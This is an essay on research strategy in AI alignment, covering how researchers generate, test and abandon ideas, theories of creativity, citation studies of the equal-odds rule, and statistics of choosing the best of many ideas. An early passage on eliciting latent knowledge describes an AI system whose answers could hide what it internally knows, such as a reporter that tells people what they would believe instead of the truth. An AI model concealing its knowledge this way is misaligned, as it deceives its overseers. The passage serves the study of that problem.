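# Producing, testing and dropping ideas in AI alignment research

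## What it means to produce and drop ideas in alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It draws on computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and its products include training methods, ways to detect unwanted behaviour in a model, and arguments about how future systems could go wrong. Most of its ideas fail, so a researcher has to decide how many to produce, how to test them and when to drop one. An idea here is a specific, testable proposal, such as a training method or an explanation of a model's behaviour. A research direction is a group of related ideas that people pursue for months or years.

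Some ideas are theoretical and some are experimental, and the same worry can lead to both. One such worry is that a model may hold information that does not appear in its answers. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a theoretical form of this problem, which it called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. For example, an AI system might guard a vault and predict what the security cameras will show. A thief could tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks normal while the system's internal calculations reflect the theft. One simple proposal is to add a component, called a "reporter", that answers questions about the vault. It would be trained on cases where people already know the right answer, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully where they do not. Researchers can examine this proposal without a computer by looking for a case in which it would fail.

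An experimental idea starts from an existing language model. For example, a researcher feeds the model statements known to be true or false, records the activity inside the network, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The researcher hopes the probe will also flag false answers when the network contains the correct information. Testing this on new examples may take only an afternoon of computing.

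### The stages of an idea

People drop most ideas soon after conceiving them, simply by letting them go. *Without Miracles*, Cziko's book on trial-and-error theories of knowledge, quotes the nineteenth-century economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who thought that great minds probably make more wrong guesses than lesser ones and that hardly a hundredth of those guesses leave any record.

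The next step is to look for flaws by thinking the idea through. The reporter proposal has a flaw, because the reporter might learn to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. In the training cases that answer is also the true one, so training cannot distinguish a reporter that does this from one that gives the true answer. Discarding the simple version takes a few hours, and the objection is still useful because it applies to many other proposals.

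Failing a quick test justifies only a narrow conclusion. If the probe works on statements about geography but fails on statements about medicine, the researcher has grounds to reject that probe, on that model, with that training data. A probe on a different layer of the network, or one trained on more examples, might still work.

Dropping an idea after months of work means ending a commitment that includes code, collaborators and a reputation for working on the subject. Researchers seldom drop an idea entirely. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety start-up Conjecture, describes progress as coming through ideas that researchers correct, adapt and often discard "except for a small bit".

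Once an idea is published, people other than its author can also decide whether to drop it. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, remarks that a published idea no longer belongs to its creator. The author may abandon it while others build on it, or defend it for years while everyone else ignores it. If the author drops an idea without publishing it, other people may spend just as many months finding the same fault.

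Advice to "drop ideas quickly" is nearly harmless for a passing thought but much more debatable for a project in its second year. The number of ideas a researcher seems to produce or drop also depends on the stage at which they are counted. Someone who publishes three papers a year may have screened out hundreds of ideas.

### Blind variation and selective retention

The best-known theory of how ideas are produced and dropped comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". Stein and Lipton (1989) explain that his wider theory of knowledge starts from the question of why organisms suit their environments and why vision and scientific theories match the world. Campbell explained all three by trial and error, which needs a source of variation, a consistent means of selection and a way to preserve the selected variants.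 He added that preserving old variants conflicts with generating new ones, so any working system has to compromise between the two.

In this theory, thought is a substitute for action that takes less effort and risk. Cziko gives the example of a blind man looking for the way out of a strange house. If he feels along the walls by hand, he may trip over furniture or fall down the stairs. A cane makes the search safer, and a device that measured distances would let him search the room from where he stands. With each method, he doesn't know where the door is until he finds it. Someone who imagines a piano in several corners of a living room before moving any furniture is searching the same way in memory. So is a researcher who looks for a counterexample before paying for a training run.

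Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, became the theory's main advocate from the 1980s and later gave it a formula. The creativity of an idea, as its own creator would judge it, is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the initial probability that the idea comes to mind, u is its final usefulness, and v is how well the person knew that usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 is unlikely, very useful and backed by an informed hunch, and it scores only about 0.41. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them gives a score of zero: a safe made of soap bubbles is original and worthless.

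In this version, blindness means a low v. *Assessing Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2012) gives the example of James Watson, who used molecular models to test four possible ways of pairing the bases in DNA. One pairing fitted perfectly and the others were useless, including the like-with-like arrangement that Watson preferred. Watson knew that one of the four had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. Simonton calls this kind of search elimination. In exploration, by contrast, nobody knows whether any candidate will work, as when a palaeontologist digs at a site that may hold no fossils. Alignment research is mostly exploration, because researchers usually don't know whether any of the ideas they are testing will work.

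Simonton has also acknowledged distorting Campbell's theory. He called it Darwinian, although Campbell did not cite Darwin, and treated "blind" as if it meant random, though Campbell did not require variations to be random. He also changed the unit from trials in thought to finished works, which are easier to count. That change led to the equal-odds rule, the claim that hits rise in proportion to output. Evidence about finished works is not enough to determine how many ideas a researcher should try and reject in private.

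The main objection to Campbell is that knowledge guides scientists' guesses. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three things that "blind" could mean. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely. It is undirected, the sense biologists use for mutations, if the factors that decide which variants survive don't influence which ones arise. It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether a variant is worth having. Scientific guesses are clearly directed. August Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both to arrive at the ring structure of benzene and to judge it. Experts do better than novices on problems that call for creative solutions, and discovery programs produce a lot of nonsense unless programmers supply them with specialist knowledge.

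Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise, but he thought their wisdom reflected knowledge that people had already gained, which does not explain the next advance. He also came to prefer the word "unjustified" to "blind". Kronfeldner replies that few people would deny this weaker form of the theory, and that the dispute is then "much ado about almost nothing". Simonton partly agrees. He grants that his version of the theory follows from the definition of creativity and can look like a tautology, but he maintains that it yields testable predictions.

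Kronfeldner has the better argument about where ideas come from. The weaker claim that remains, that expertise improves the odds of a guess, perhaps greatly, but somebody still has to test it, is enough for a theory of research strategy. How much expertise helps in alignment is harder to say, because knowledge that once usefully narrowed a search can later mislead, as the Earth-centred model of the universe did in astronomy.

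Gabora (2013) raises a separate difficulty, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches did not all face the same test. Something similar happens with alignment ideas. Anyone who has understood the objection to the simple reporter will check whether each later proposal rewards the truth or only what people would believe. Successive ideas are therefore not independent draws, and simple calculations about large numbers of ideas need to correct for this.

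### Pursuit and acceptance

A filter, meaning any test or judgement that decides which ideas to keep, can help settle whether an idea is true or whether it deserves more work. People often confuse these two purposes. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished them in 1977 as acceptance and pursuit. His rule, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, is to accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and to pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. Suppose an old approach has solved forty problems but none in the past five years, while a new one has solved five, all last year. A scientist who follows Laudan relies on the old approach and works on the new one.

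Copernicus's Sun-centred system did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's, as Conjecture points out, so an astronomer of the time could have had good reason to work on it and little reason to believe it. Cabrera thinks both sides of the dispute over string theory in physics mistake reasons to work on the theory for reasons to believe it. Critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, and some defenders want to broaden the method to fit the theory.

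Laudan's rule is difficult to apply because it requires counting solved problems, and there is no agreed way to count them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the "problem of the planets", which could be counted as one problem or eight. Alignment researchers would have at least as much trouble. If a training method stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, some of them would call that a solved problem, and others would say the method only treats a symptom. Philosophers have since suggested other grounds for pursuit, and *Rationally warranted promise* lists several, including an idea's empirical fertility and its potential coherence. These are reasonable things to look for, but they do not provide a numerical threshold for dropping an idea.

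Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, came closer to a rule for when to abandon research. He argued that a research programme degenerates when its supporters keep adjusting it to cope with failures and the adjustments yield no new predictions. In his view, scientists should leave it once it has degenerated far enough and a healthier rival exists, but he never specified how far is far enough. Requiring a rival is also a problem in a young field, where a poor direction may have nothing better to replace it.

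Refuting an idea means showing that it is false or that the method does not work, while dropping it means no longer spending time on it. Researchers can have good reasons to drop an idea without refuting it, because the decisive test requires too many resources, another idea looks more promising, or a different group has better equipment. Work on a problem can also be productive even when the proposed solutions are rejected. In its essay, Conjecture disagrees with every solution proposed for ELK but still considers ELK productive, because people had to either solve the problem or explain what made it impossible.

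Confusing abandonment with refutation causes two problems. Colleagues who think an abandoned idea was refuted won't return to it when better models make it testable. And a researcher who waits for a refutation before stopping may never stop, because a loosely stated idea can be made to fit almost any result. Occasionally a proof does settle the question for everyone. A reader who replied to Conjecture's essay gave the example of fifth-degree equations, which mathematicians proved have no general solution in radicals, and argued that some people should look for impossibility proofs in alignment too.

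### Three features of alignment

Alignment has no agreed paradigm. In what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a framework, use it to solve problems and rarely question it. The AI safety company Conjecture reviewed seven conceptual approaches to alignment, ranging from neuroscience to theorems about when AI systems would seek power. It judged none of them sufficient alone and wanted more work on all of them. Experiments on language models have taken up more of the field since 2022, but researchers still don't agree on what a solution would look like. Simonton argues that a scientist's opinion of an idea will usually match that of colleagues in a high-consensus field, but can differ widely from it in a low-consensus one. One colleague's dismissal or enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of an idea's merit in a low-consensus field.

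Conjecture concludes that the field needs variety, and supports this with examples of ideas that looked poor at first and later proved important. The examples show that such ideas can succeed, but not how often, because, as one reader objected, the list omits ideas that looked poor and were poor. A more serious objection in the same discussion is that histories of science credit an idea that turns out to be useful for anything, whereas an alignment idea has to help with one particular problem.

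Failures may also go undetected in current models. A training method can look sound because today's model lacks the ability or opportunity to exploit its flaw, while a more capable successor may have both. In Campbell's terms, the researcher is selecting by a substitute criterion, performance on current models, which may diverge from what matters. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than in a field where engineers can test the finished product. A method that fails now may still work later, because some methods depend on abilities that only later models have.

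Time is also limited. If powerful AI systems arrive before anyone knows how to align them, a correct idea that matures later may be useless. Forecasts of the time left vary, but any deadline makes both mistakes more serious. A year spent on a hopeless direction uses up a larger share of the time left, and a good direction that people abandon too early may not get another chance. A deadline also makes testing several ideas side by side more attractive than trying them in turn, although this loses Gabora's effect, in which each attempt improves the standards for the next.

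Under these conditions, anyone setting a strategy for alignment research has to answer four practical questions. How many ideas should a researcher or group produce for each one they pursue? Which tests should an idea face, and in what order, when the easiest tests to run may not reveal the failure that matters? When should people drop an idea, given that they will seldom have refuted it? And who should decide: the researcher who knows the idea best and has the most invested in it, a supervisor, a funder, or an AI agent that runs the experiments?

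## The equal-odds rule and the evidence for it

How many ideas a researcher should produce depends partly on whether prolific people do better or worse work than others. According to the equal-odds rule they do neither, on average. Psychologists write the rule as

H = ρT + u

where H is a person's number of hits, T is their total number of works, ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the average hit rate, and u is the difference between that person's hits and the number the average rate would give. Suppose ρ is 0.05. Someone who publishes 20 papers can expect one hit and someone who publishes 100 can expect five, but the chance per paper is one in twenty for both. If papers succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 64% with 20 papers and more than 99% with 100.

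The formula predicts that hits rise in a straight line with output and that the hit rate, H/T, has no correlation with output. The second prediction is more demanding, because hits can rise with output even while the rate falls. For example, if people with 20 papers averaged one hit and people with 100 averaged three, the prolific group would have more hits but a lower hit rate, 3% instead of 5%. In *Disentangling Quantity and Quality in the Assessment of Creative Productions*, Forthmann asks whether quantity leads to quality or the two trade off. Prolific people should have lower hit rates if good work takes time, and higher ones if persistence improves the work. The equal-odds rule falls between these cases, predicting that prolific people have about the same hit rate as others on average.

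The rule can apply across people or within one person's career. Across people, it implies that researchers with 100 papers have the same average hit rate as researchers with 20. Within a career, it implies that a researcher's hit rate is the same in busy years as in quiet ones and shows no trend with age. One version could hold without the other. For example, everyone's hit rate might fall with age, while prolific and less prolific people of the same age had equal rates.

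Despite its name, the ordinary equal-odds rule allows researchers to have different hit rates, such as 2% and 10%, as long as higher rates don't tend to go with higher or lower output. Only the strict version gives everyone the same hit rate, ρ. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) worked out how much people's results should vary under the strict version, for comparison with real data. At a shared hit rate of 5%, chance alone would give nearly everyone with 100 papers between one and nine hits. A wider spread means that hit rates differ between people, while a significantly narrower one is strong evidence against every version of the rule.

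### Comparing people

The broadest test covers 1,520,967 inventors with US patents, 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries and 20,296 scientists from many disciplines. Total citations correlate with output at .59 to .77, as expected, since anyone who publishes more has more works that can be cited. Average citations per work are more informative, and they correlate with output at only −.0004 to .07. Even at .07, output accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in average citations. The correlation was closest to zero among the psychologists, the most uniform group.

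These figures concern citations, which are not quite the same as hits. The formula counts each work as a hit or a miss, but a citation total gives a paper with 500 citations fifty times the weight of a paper with ten.

The rule also predicts how much individuals will vary around the average. Someone with four papers can have at most four hits, while someone with 100 could have none or dozens. On a chart of hits against output, the points should therefore spread out around a rising line as output increases, a shape psychologists call a tilted funnel. All three groups show this pattern. Among people with few citations for their output (the 10th percentile), one standard deviation more output goes with .10 to .21 standard deviations more citations. Among those with many (the 90th percentile), it goes with 1.18 to 1.49. A prolific researcher with almost no hits is therefore consistent with the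 rule. The funnel is weak evidence for the rule, though, because the same shape would appear if the hit rate rose or fell slightly with output.

Swedish data fit the rule less well. In *Does Quantity Make a Difference?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015) analysed about 48,000 researchers, using papers from 2008 to 2011 and citations up to 2014. A researcher's total number of papers correlated at about .5 with their number in the most-cited 1% and .78 with their number in the top 10%. They concluded that publishing more papers strongly increases the number of important ones.

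In their figures, the hit rate also rises with output. The 6.3% of researchers who had more than eleven papers accounted for 37% of all papers but 53% of those in the top 1%. Under equal odds, the two shares would match. The table below gives the hit rate at each level of output, calculated as the average number of "outstandingly cited" papers per researcher divided by the average number of papers. Outstandingly cited papers are roughly the top 2 to 3% of their subject.

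| Papers in four years | Outstanding papers per researcher, medical and life sciences | Per 100 papers, medical and life sciences | Per 100 papers, natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3–4 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5–8 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 9–16 | 0.44 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 17–32 | 1.05 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| More than 32 | 3.45 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

The rates for researchers with one paper are approximate because the published averages are rounded, but in both fields the most prolific group has at least roughly double the rate of the least prolific. Most of the rise occurs above 16 papers. Co-authorship may explain part of it, since a paper with ten authors counts once for each of them. When van den Besselaar and Sandström divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the correlations fell by .15 to .20, but the overall pattern remained.

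The Swedish results can be reconciled with the near-zero correlations. Only about 1.2% of the Swedish researchers are in the most prolific group, so their higher rate would barely change a correlation calculated over everyone. Average citations also vary widely among people with two or three papers, and this noise can hide a weak trend. Equal odds seems to be a good approximation for most researchers, but it seems to underestimate the rate for the most prolific.

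### The timing of hits within a career

Simonton's early evidence came from small groups of eminent people. His *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes his own publications, includes a 1977 study that divided the lives of ten classical composers into five-year periods and used a citation criterion to separate major works from minor ones. The quality of their output depended probabilistically on its quantity. A 1985 study of ten psychologists who had won an award for distinguished contributions tested whether hit rates rise with expertise, fall as youthful enthusiasm fades, peak at some age or stay constant. The constant rate fitted best, both within careers and across them. But because the study covered only ten award winners, it cannot show what happens to people who publish steadily for decades without a hit.

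In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues followed 2,887 physicists and counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists, though, published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates the same. The shuffled careers showed the same pattern, so the number of papers physicists published at each stage was enough to explain it.

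Random timing is compatible with large differences between people. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all papers' citations come from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This model, which is close to the strict version of the equal-odds rule, gave the wrong relationship between a scientist's output and the citations of their best paper. It also couldn't explain why the people who wrote the most-cited papers had usually written other well-cited papers too.

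Their other model fitted the data much better. It sets

c = Q × p

where c is a paper's citations after ten years, p is the potential of the project, which comes by luck from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a multiplier that belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. The differences in Q are large. Three physicists who had each published about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With the published parameters, a paper has about a 1 in 13 chance of passing 100 citations if its author's Q is 10, and about a 1 in 7,000 chance if it is 1.2.

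Output therefore matters much more for some scientists than for others. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, while a scientist with a Q of 10 and the same output can expect 250. Doubling output adds about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about .34 between the logarithms of Q and output, although they call the link slight. Physicists who publish more thus tend to write somewhat better-cited papers, as in the Swedish data.

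Q may reflect lasting differences between scientists other than talent. Sinatra and colleagues point out that the mathematics would be the same either way, and they leave open how much Q depends on education, institution or the size of the research community. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that relies more on chance. Scientists copy many of their references from other papers' reference lists, so papers that already have citations gain more of them. An updated model of this copying can also produce scientists with many highly cited papers.

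A scientist's most-cited papers also tend to cluster in time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and several thousand artists and film directors. Each of a scientist's three most-cited papers was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, as Sinatra and colleagues had found, but the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in random order. This study is not independent of the three-group test, whose scientists came from a slightly larger version of the same collection.

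Liu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the quality of a scientist's work stays at a typical level, jumps to a higher one for a few years, and then drops back. They estimate that 90% of scientists have at least one hot streak, and that 68% of those have only one. Streaks most often last about 3.7 years. They begin at a random point in the sequence of papers, which is why the best paper can appear anywhere even though hits come in groups. The 90% estimate depends on fitting the model to each career, so the exact number of streaks is less certain than the clustering of the top papers.

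Scientists publish no more during a hot streak than at other times, so the odds per paper vary within a career, and output doesn't explain when they improve. Liu and colleagues identified streaks from citations counted ten years after publication, so researchers can't use this method to recognize a streak in time to work faster during it. The study also did not establish what causes streaks. A sudden rise and a sudden fall fitted the data better than the patterns expected if streaks came from a breakthrough idea that led to several papers or from a fruitful collaboration.

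A more serious exception appears after tenure, the permanent post that US universities offer after a trial period. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 faculty members from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, they kept publishing at close to their earlier peak rate after tenure. But both the number and the proportion of their papers in the most-cited 5% generally fell, whereas equal odds within a career would predict a steady supply of hits. Their most-cited paper also tended to come before tenure. In comparison groups of researchers who were not on a tenure line, the most-cited paper still came at a random point.

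Random timing may therefore hold only while a researcher's incentives stay roughly the same. A hit can save a researcher's career before tenure, but after tenure the same person can take more risks. About two-thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic after tenure. Work far from a researcher's earlier field tends to have a lower hit rate, so the change of subject may account for some of the fall.

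### Producing more to get more hits

People with high output may also have more money, students, time or ability, so comparisons across people don't establish that a researcher who wants more hits should produce more. That advice depends on whether the same person would have more hits after speeding up.

Suppose a researcher has 100 weeks and can write either five papers at 20 weeks each or ten at 10 weeks each. At a hit rate of 5%, the five slower papers would produce 0.25 expected hits. The ten faster papers would do better only if their hit rate stayed above 2.5%. Comparing different researchers can't show whether it would. If those with the most funding publish the most, hit rates could look flat across the group even though hurrying would lower each person's hit rate.

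Limited effort can even reverse the relationship between output and importance. *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) mathematically models researchers who divide a fixed amount of effort between venues that demand more or less work per paper. Higher-impact researchers publish more in the top venue, but those papers take more effort, so they can end up with fewer papers in total. The model shows that this is possible but does not establish how common it is.

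Some ways of raising output do seem to produce weaker papers. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, examines "bursts" of closely related submissions by the same first author. Of 37,904 papers from January to October 2026, 447 belonged to a burst. These papers were about half as likely as others from the same month to reach the top tenth for early citations (risk ratio 0.49, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.70). For the 321 papers submitted after a closely related one, the ratio was 0.23.

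This is the most recent evidence on the question, but the developers added the definition of a burst after their main test, and a few months of citations give only an early impression. Two similar papers may also split the citations that one longer paper would have received. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every extra paper as an independent attempt, since five papers on variations of one method are closer to one attempt than to five.

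The data also begin at publication, after researchers have rejected most of their ideas. One researcher might consider 200 ideas and another 40. If each publishes the 20 that meet the same standard and has one hit, publication records will show a 5% hit rate for both, even though their hit rates per idea are 0.5% and 2.5%. If authors and journals hold every paper to roughly the same standard, that alone could even create the equal-odds pattern, because published papers would have similar chances of becoming hits however many each person writes.

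Tests of creative thinking measure something closer to raw ideas. In *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds*, Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke applied the rule to such tests in groups of 462 and 331 people to examine whether a model based on chance leaves room for differences in cognitive ability. But test answers have not been through months of experiments and criticism, so even a perfect fit would be weak evidence about research ideas.

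The people in the larger studies are a selected group too. The 20,296 scientists all had careers of at least 20 years and at least 15 publications. The physicists had also published for at least 20 years, with no gap of more than five years. Both samples therefore exclude scientists who left research early. If those scientists had lower hit rates than the ones who stayed, excluding them raises the average hit rate among low-output scientists, which could hide a tendency for hit rates to rise with output. The psychology sample provides a partial check, because it included 81.6% of psychology researchers in German-speaking countries in 2010. The correlation was still close to zero, but this sample also excluded anyone who had already left the field.

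### Hits in alignment research

Citations may be a poor measure of how much a piece of work helps with alignment. A method that makes chatbots more pleasant to use could attract thousands of citations without addressing the most dangerous failures. A short, convincing argument that a popular approach cannot work might attract few, because the people it persuades stop writing about that approach.

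*Counting publications and citations* (Waltman, van Eck and Wouters, 2013) uses a simple model to show how an imperfect measure can favour quantity. In the model, 10% of papers have a high impact and 10% are highly cited. A high-impact paper has a 30% chance of being highly cited, and a low-impact paper about 8%. A researcher with 100 high-impact papers can expect 30 highly cited ones, while a researcher with 500 low-impact papers can expect 39 and so appears more successful, despite having contributed almost nothing.

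Using the proportion of highly cited papers would rank these two correctly, but it can penalize a researcher who has produced more important work. A third researcher in the example has 200 high-impact papers and 50 low-impact ones, and can expect 64 of them, or about 26%, to be highly cited. That is below the first researcher's 30%, even though the third has produced twice as much important work. The percentages are invented, and citation databases don't show the true ones. In alignment, the overlap between highly cited and high-impact papers could easily be smaller than in Waltman and colleagues' example, because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

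Another obstacle is that most experimental work on aligning language models is less than ten years old. Sinatra and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both waited ten years before counting a paper's citations. A test of the equal-odds rule in alignment now would have to use early citations or expert opinion, and either could make fashionable work look useful.

The rule is still somewhat useful as a starting assumption. Without other information, an alignment researcher who publishes a lot deserves the same confidence per paper as one who publishes slowly. A short run of failures is also weak evidence about a person. With a hit rate of 5%, 36% of researchers would have no hits in their first 20 papers, and with a hit rate of 10%, 12% would have none. Many alignment researchers have written fewer than 20 papers, so a supervisor or funder who looks only for hits often can't tell a good record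 from an average one. The quality of the ordinary papers is more informative. In physics, Sinatra and colleagues could estimate Q to within about 10% from 20 papers because they used the citations of every paper, not just the hits.

If alignment researchers differ in Q as much as physicists do, many of them would gain more from choosing better problems or running better tests than from producing more. It is unclear how much they can improve at this, since Q stayed fairly stable through most physicists' careers. It is also unclear whether the differences are as large in alignment, where methods and questions change quickly and experience may go out of date.

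To decide whether to try one more idea, a researcher needs to know what resources the test will take and how likely the idea is to beat the best one so far. The equal-odds rule doesn't provide either. The likelihood depends on how widely the quality of ideas varies and how well the researcher can recognize a good one.

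## When more ideas give a better best idea

Another idea improves the final choice only if it is better than all the earlier ones. If a researcher's ideas are independent and equally promising beforehand, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, use a statistical model that treats producing ideas as drawing repeatedly from a distribution of quality. In the model, the quality of the idea a group picks depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can judge them. Girotra and his colleagues argue that most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 terrible ones than 100 decent ones. The same is probably true in alignment research, as long as researchers can identify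 and discard the 99 terrible ideas with little effort.

### The expected best of n ideas

Let F(z) be the probability that a single idea has quality z or lower. The best of n independent ideas is no better than z only if none of them is, and the probability of that is F(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best idea's quality, so its expected value is

E(n) = ∫ z × n × F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(z) dz

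where f is the density for a single idea. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best of 10 ideas is 1.54 standard deviations above the average. It is 2.51 for 100 ideas and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 ideas to 100 therefore takes 90 more ideas and adds 0.97 standard deviations, while the next 900 ideas add only 0.73. Each idea in the second batch adds about a thirteenth as much as each one in the first.

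A wider spread can make up for a lower average. Suppose cautious ideas have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while bold ones have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For someone who will try only one idea, a cautious one is the better choice. But with ten ideas, the expected best is 1.81 for bold ideas and 1.54 for cautious ones, and with 100 it is 3.26 for bold ideas and 2.51 for cautious ones.

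Returns fall more slowly if quality has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good ideas are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. In a normal distribution, a result six standard deviations above the average is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. In one heavy-tailed distribution, doubling an already very high level of quality makes it only about 16 times rarer. Girotra and colleagues' appendix gives a formula that covers such cases, from which the expected gain over an average idea is

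gain = σ × Γ(1 − ξ) × (n^ξ − 1) / ξ

where σ sets the scale, Γ is the gamma function (an extension of factorials to fractions) and ξ, the Greek letter xi, measures how heavy the tail is. The table compares the normal distribution with two members of this family. In the first, ξ is 0 and the formula reduces to σ × ln n. In the second, ξ is 0.25, which is the 16-times case.

| Number of ideas | Normal | ξ = 0 | Heavy tail, ξ = 0.25 |
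|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.59 | 5.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.39 | 10.89 |

All figures are in standard deviations above the average. The tail makes little difference with ten ideas, but with 1,000, the best idea from a heavy-tailed distribution is more than three times as far above average as the best from a normal one. Even with a heavy tail, the thousandth idea has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best, but when it is, the improvement tends to be large. Citation counts have a heavy tail, but the case for trying a thousand alignment ideas depends on whether their usefulness does too, which nobody has measured.

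These figures also assume independent ideas. If 100 ideas are ten ideas with nine trivial variations each, the expected best is 1.54, the same as for ten. When every pair of ideas has a correlation of ρ in quality, the figure for a normal distribution is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, 100 ideas have an expected best of 1.77, about the same as 16 independent ones. At 0.8, their expected best is lower than that of five independent ideas. A hundred settings of one training method may therefore improve the result less than five different methods would.

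### Choosing with an imperfect filter

Researchers can't see an idea's true quality, so they pick the idea that scores highest on some filter, such as an experiment or a colleague's opinion. Let r be the correlation between the filter's scores and true quality. If quality and the filter's errors are both normal, an idea that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores is, on average, E(n) standard deviations up, so

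expected quality of the pick = r × E(n)

Ten ideas and a filter with r = 0.9 give an expected quality of 1.39. A hundred ideas and a filter with r = 0.5 give only 1.25, and it would take more than 200 ideas to reach 1.39 with that filter. With r = 0.2, even a thousand ideas give 0.65, less than the 0.85 expected from three ideas and a perfect filter.

Better filtering usually takes resources that could have gone into more ideas. Suppose a researcher can do 100 runs of an experiment, and a single run has r = 0.5. Testing 100 ideas once each gives an expected quality of 1.25. Testing 25 ideas four times each and averaging the results raises r to 0.76 and the expected quality to 1.49. Testing ten ideas ten times each raises r further, to 0.88, but the expected quality falls to 1.35 because there are too few ideas to choose from. Testing every idea once and repeating the test only for the leaders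 is usually better still. All of this assumes that errors are independent between runs. Repeating an experiment doesn't help with a flaw that affects every run in the same way.

Selection also makes the winner look better than it is, an effect called the winner's curse. The top idea is likely to be both good and lucky, and the luck won't carry over to the next test. With r = 0.5, the best of 100 ideas appears to be 5.0 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is 1.25, so only a quarter of its apparent advantage is real. In general the real share is r², which is 81% at r = 0.9.

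The gap grows with the number of ideas. At r = 0.5, the top score overstates the winner's quality by 2.3 standard deviations with ten ideas and by 3.8 with 100. The winner may still be the best choice among the new ideas, since the same correction applies to all of them if they have had the same test. But comparing its score with that of an established method that has been through many tests can mislead, because the new idea's score contains much more luck. Retesting only the winner on data not used to choose it removes the bias.

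### Experiments on idea generation

Psychologists have studied the number and quality of ideas mostly through brainstorming, a method the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularized in the 1950s. Its rules are to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's ideas, and postpone criticism. Osborn expected people to think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

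*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) found that people working alone produced more ideas in total, and more good ones, than the same number working as a group. In the first experiment, 48 German high-school students spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, some in groups of four and others alone. Diehl and Stroebe then combined the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. The groups averaged 24 to 32 ideas, depending on the instructions, while the combined lists averaged 65 to 84. The combined lists contained 5.7 to 13.3 good ideas, compared with 2 to 3 for the groups. Average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly.

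The number of ideas correlated at .82 with the number of good ones. Some of that correlation is automatic because the good ideas are included in the total, just as each paper's citations add to total citations. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) gives a correlation of .893 for 69 brainstorming groups, which may also be partly automatic because the groups had between three and eight members, and a larger group would tend to have more ideas of every kind.

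Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss in groups to waiting to speak. In their fourth experiment, 60 students sat in separate rooms or worked in ordinary groups. Some of those in separate rooms had lights that showed when another member was speaking, and had to stay silent until the lights went off. Sets of four who had to wait produced 38 to 46 ideas, whether or not they could hear one another, and ordinary groups produced 56. Those in separate rooms who could speak at any time produced 103 to 106. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), a later meta-analysis, found that groups generally produced fewer and worse ideas, and that larger groups lost more.

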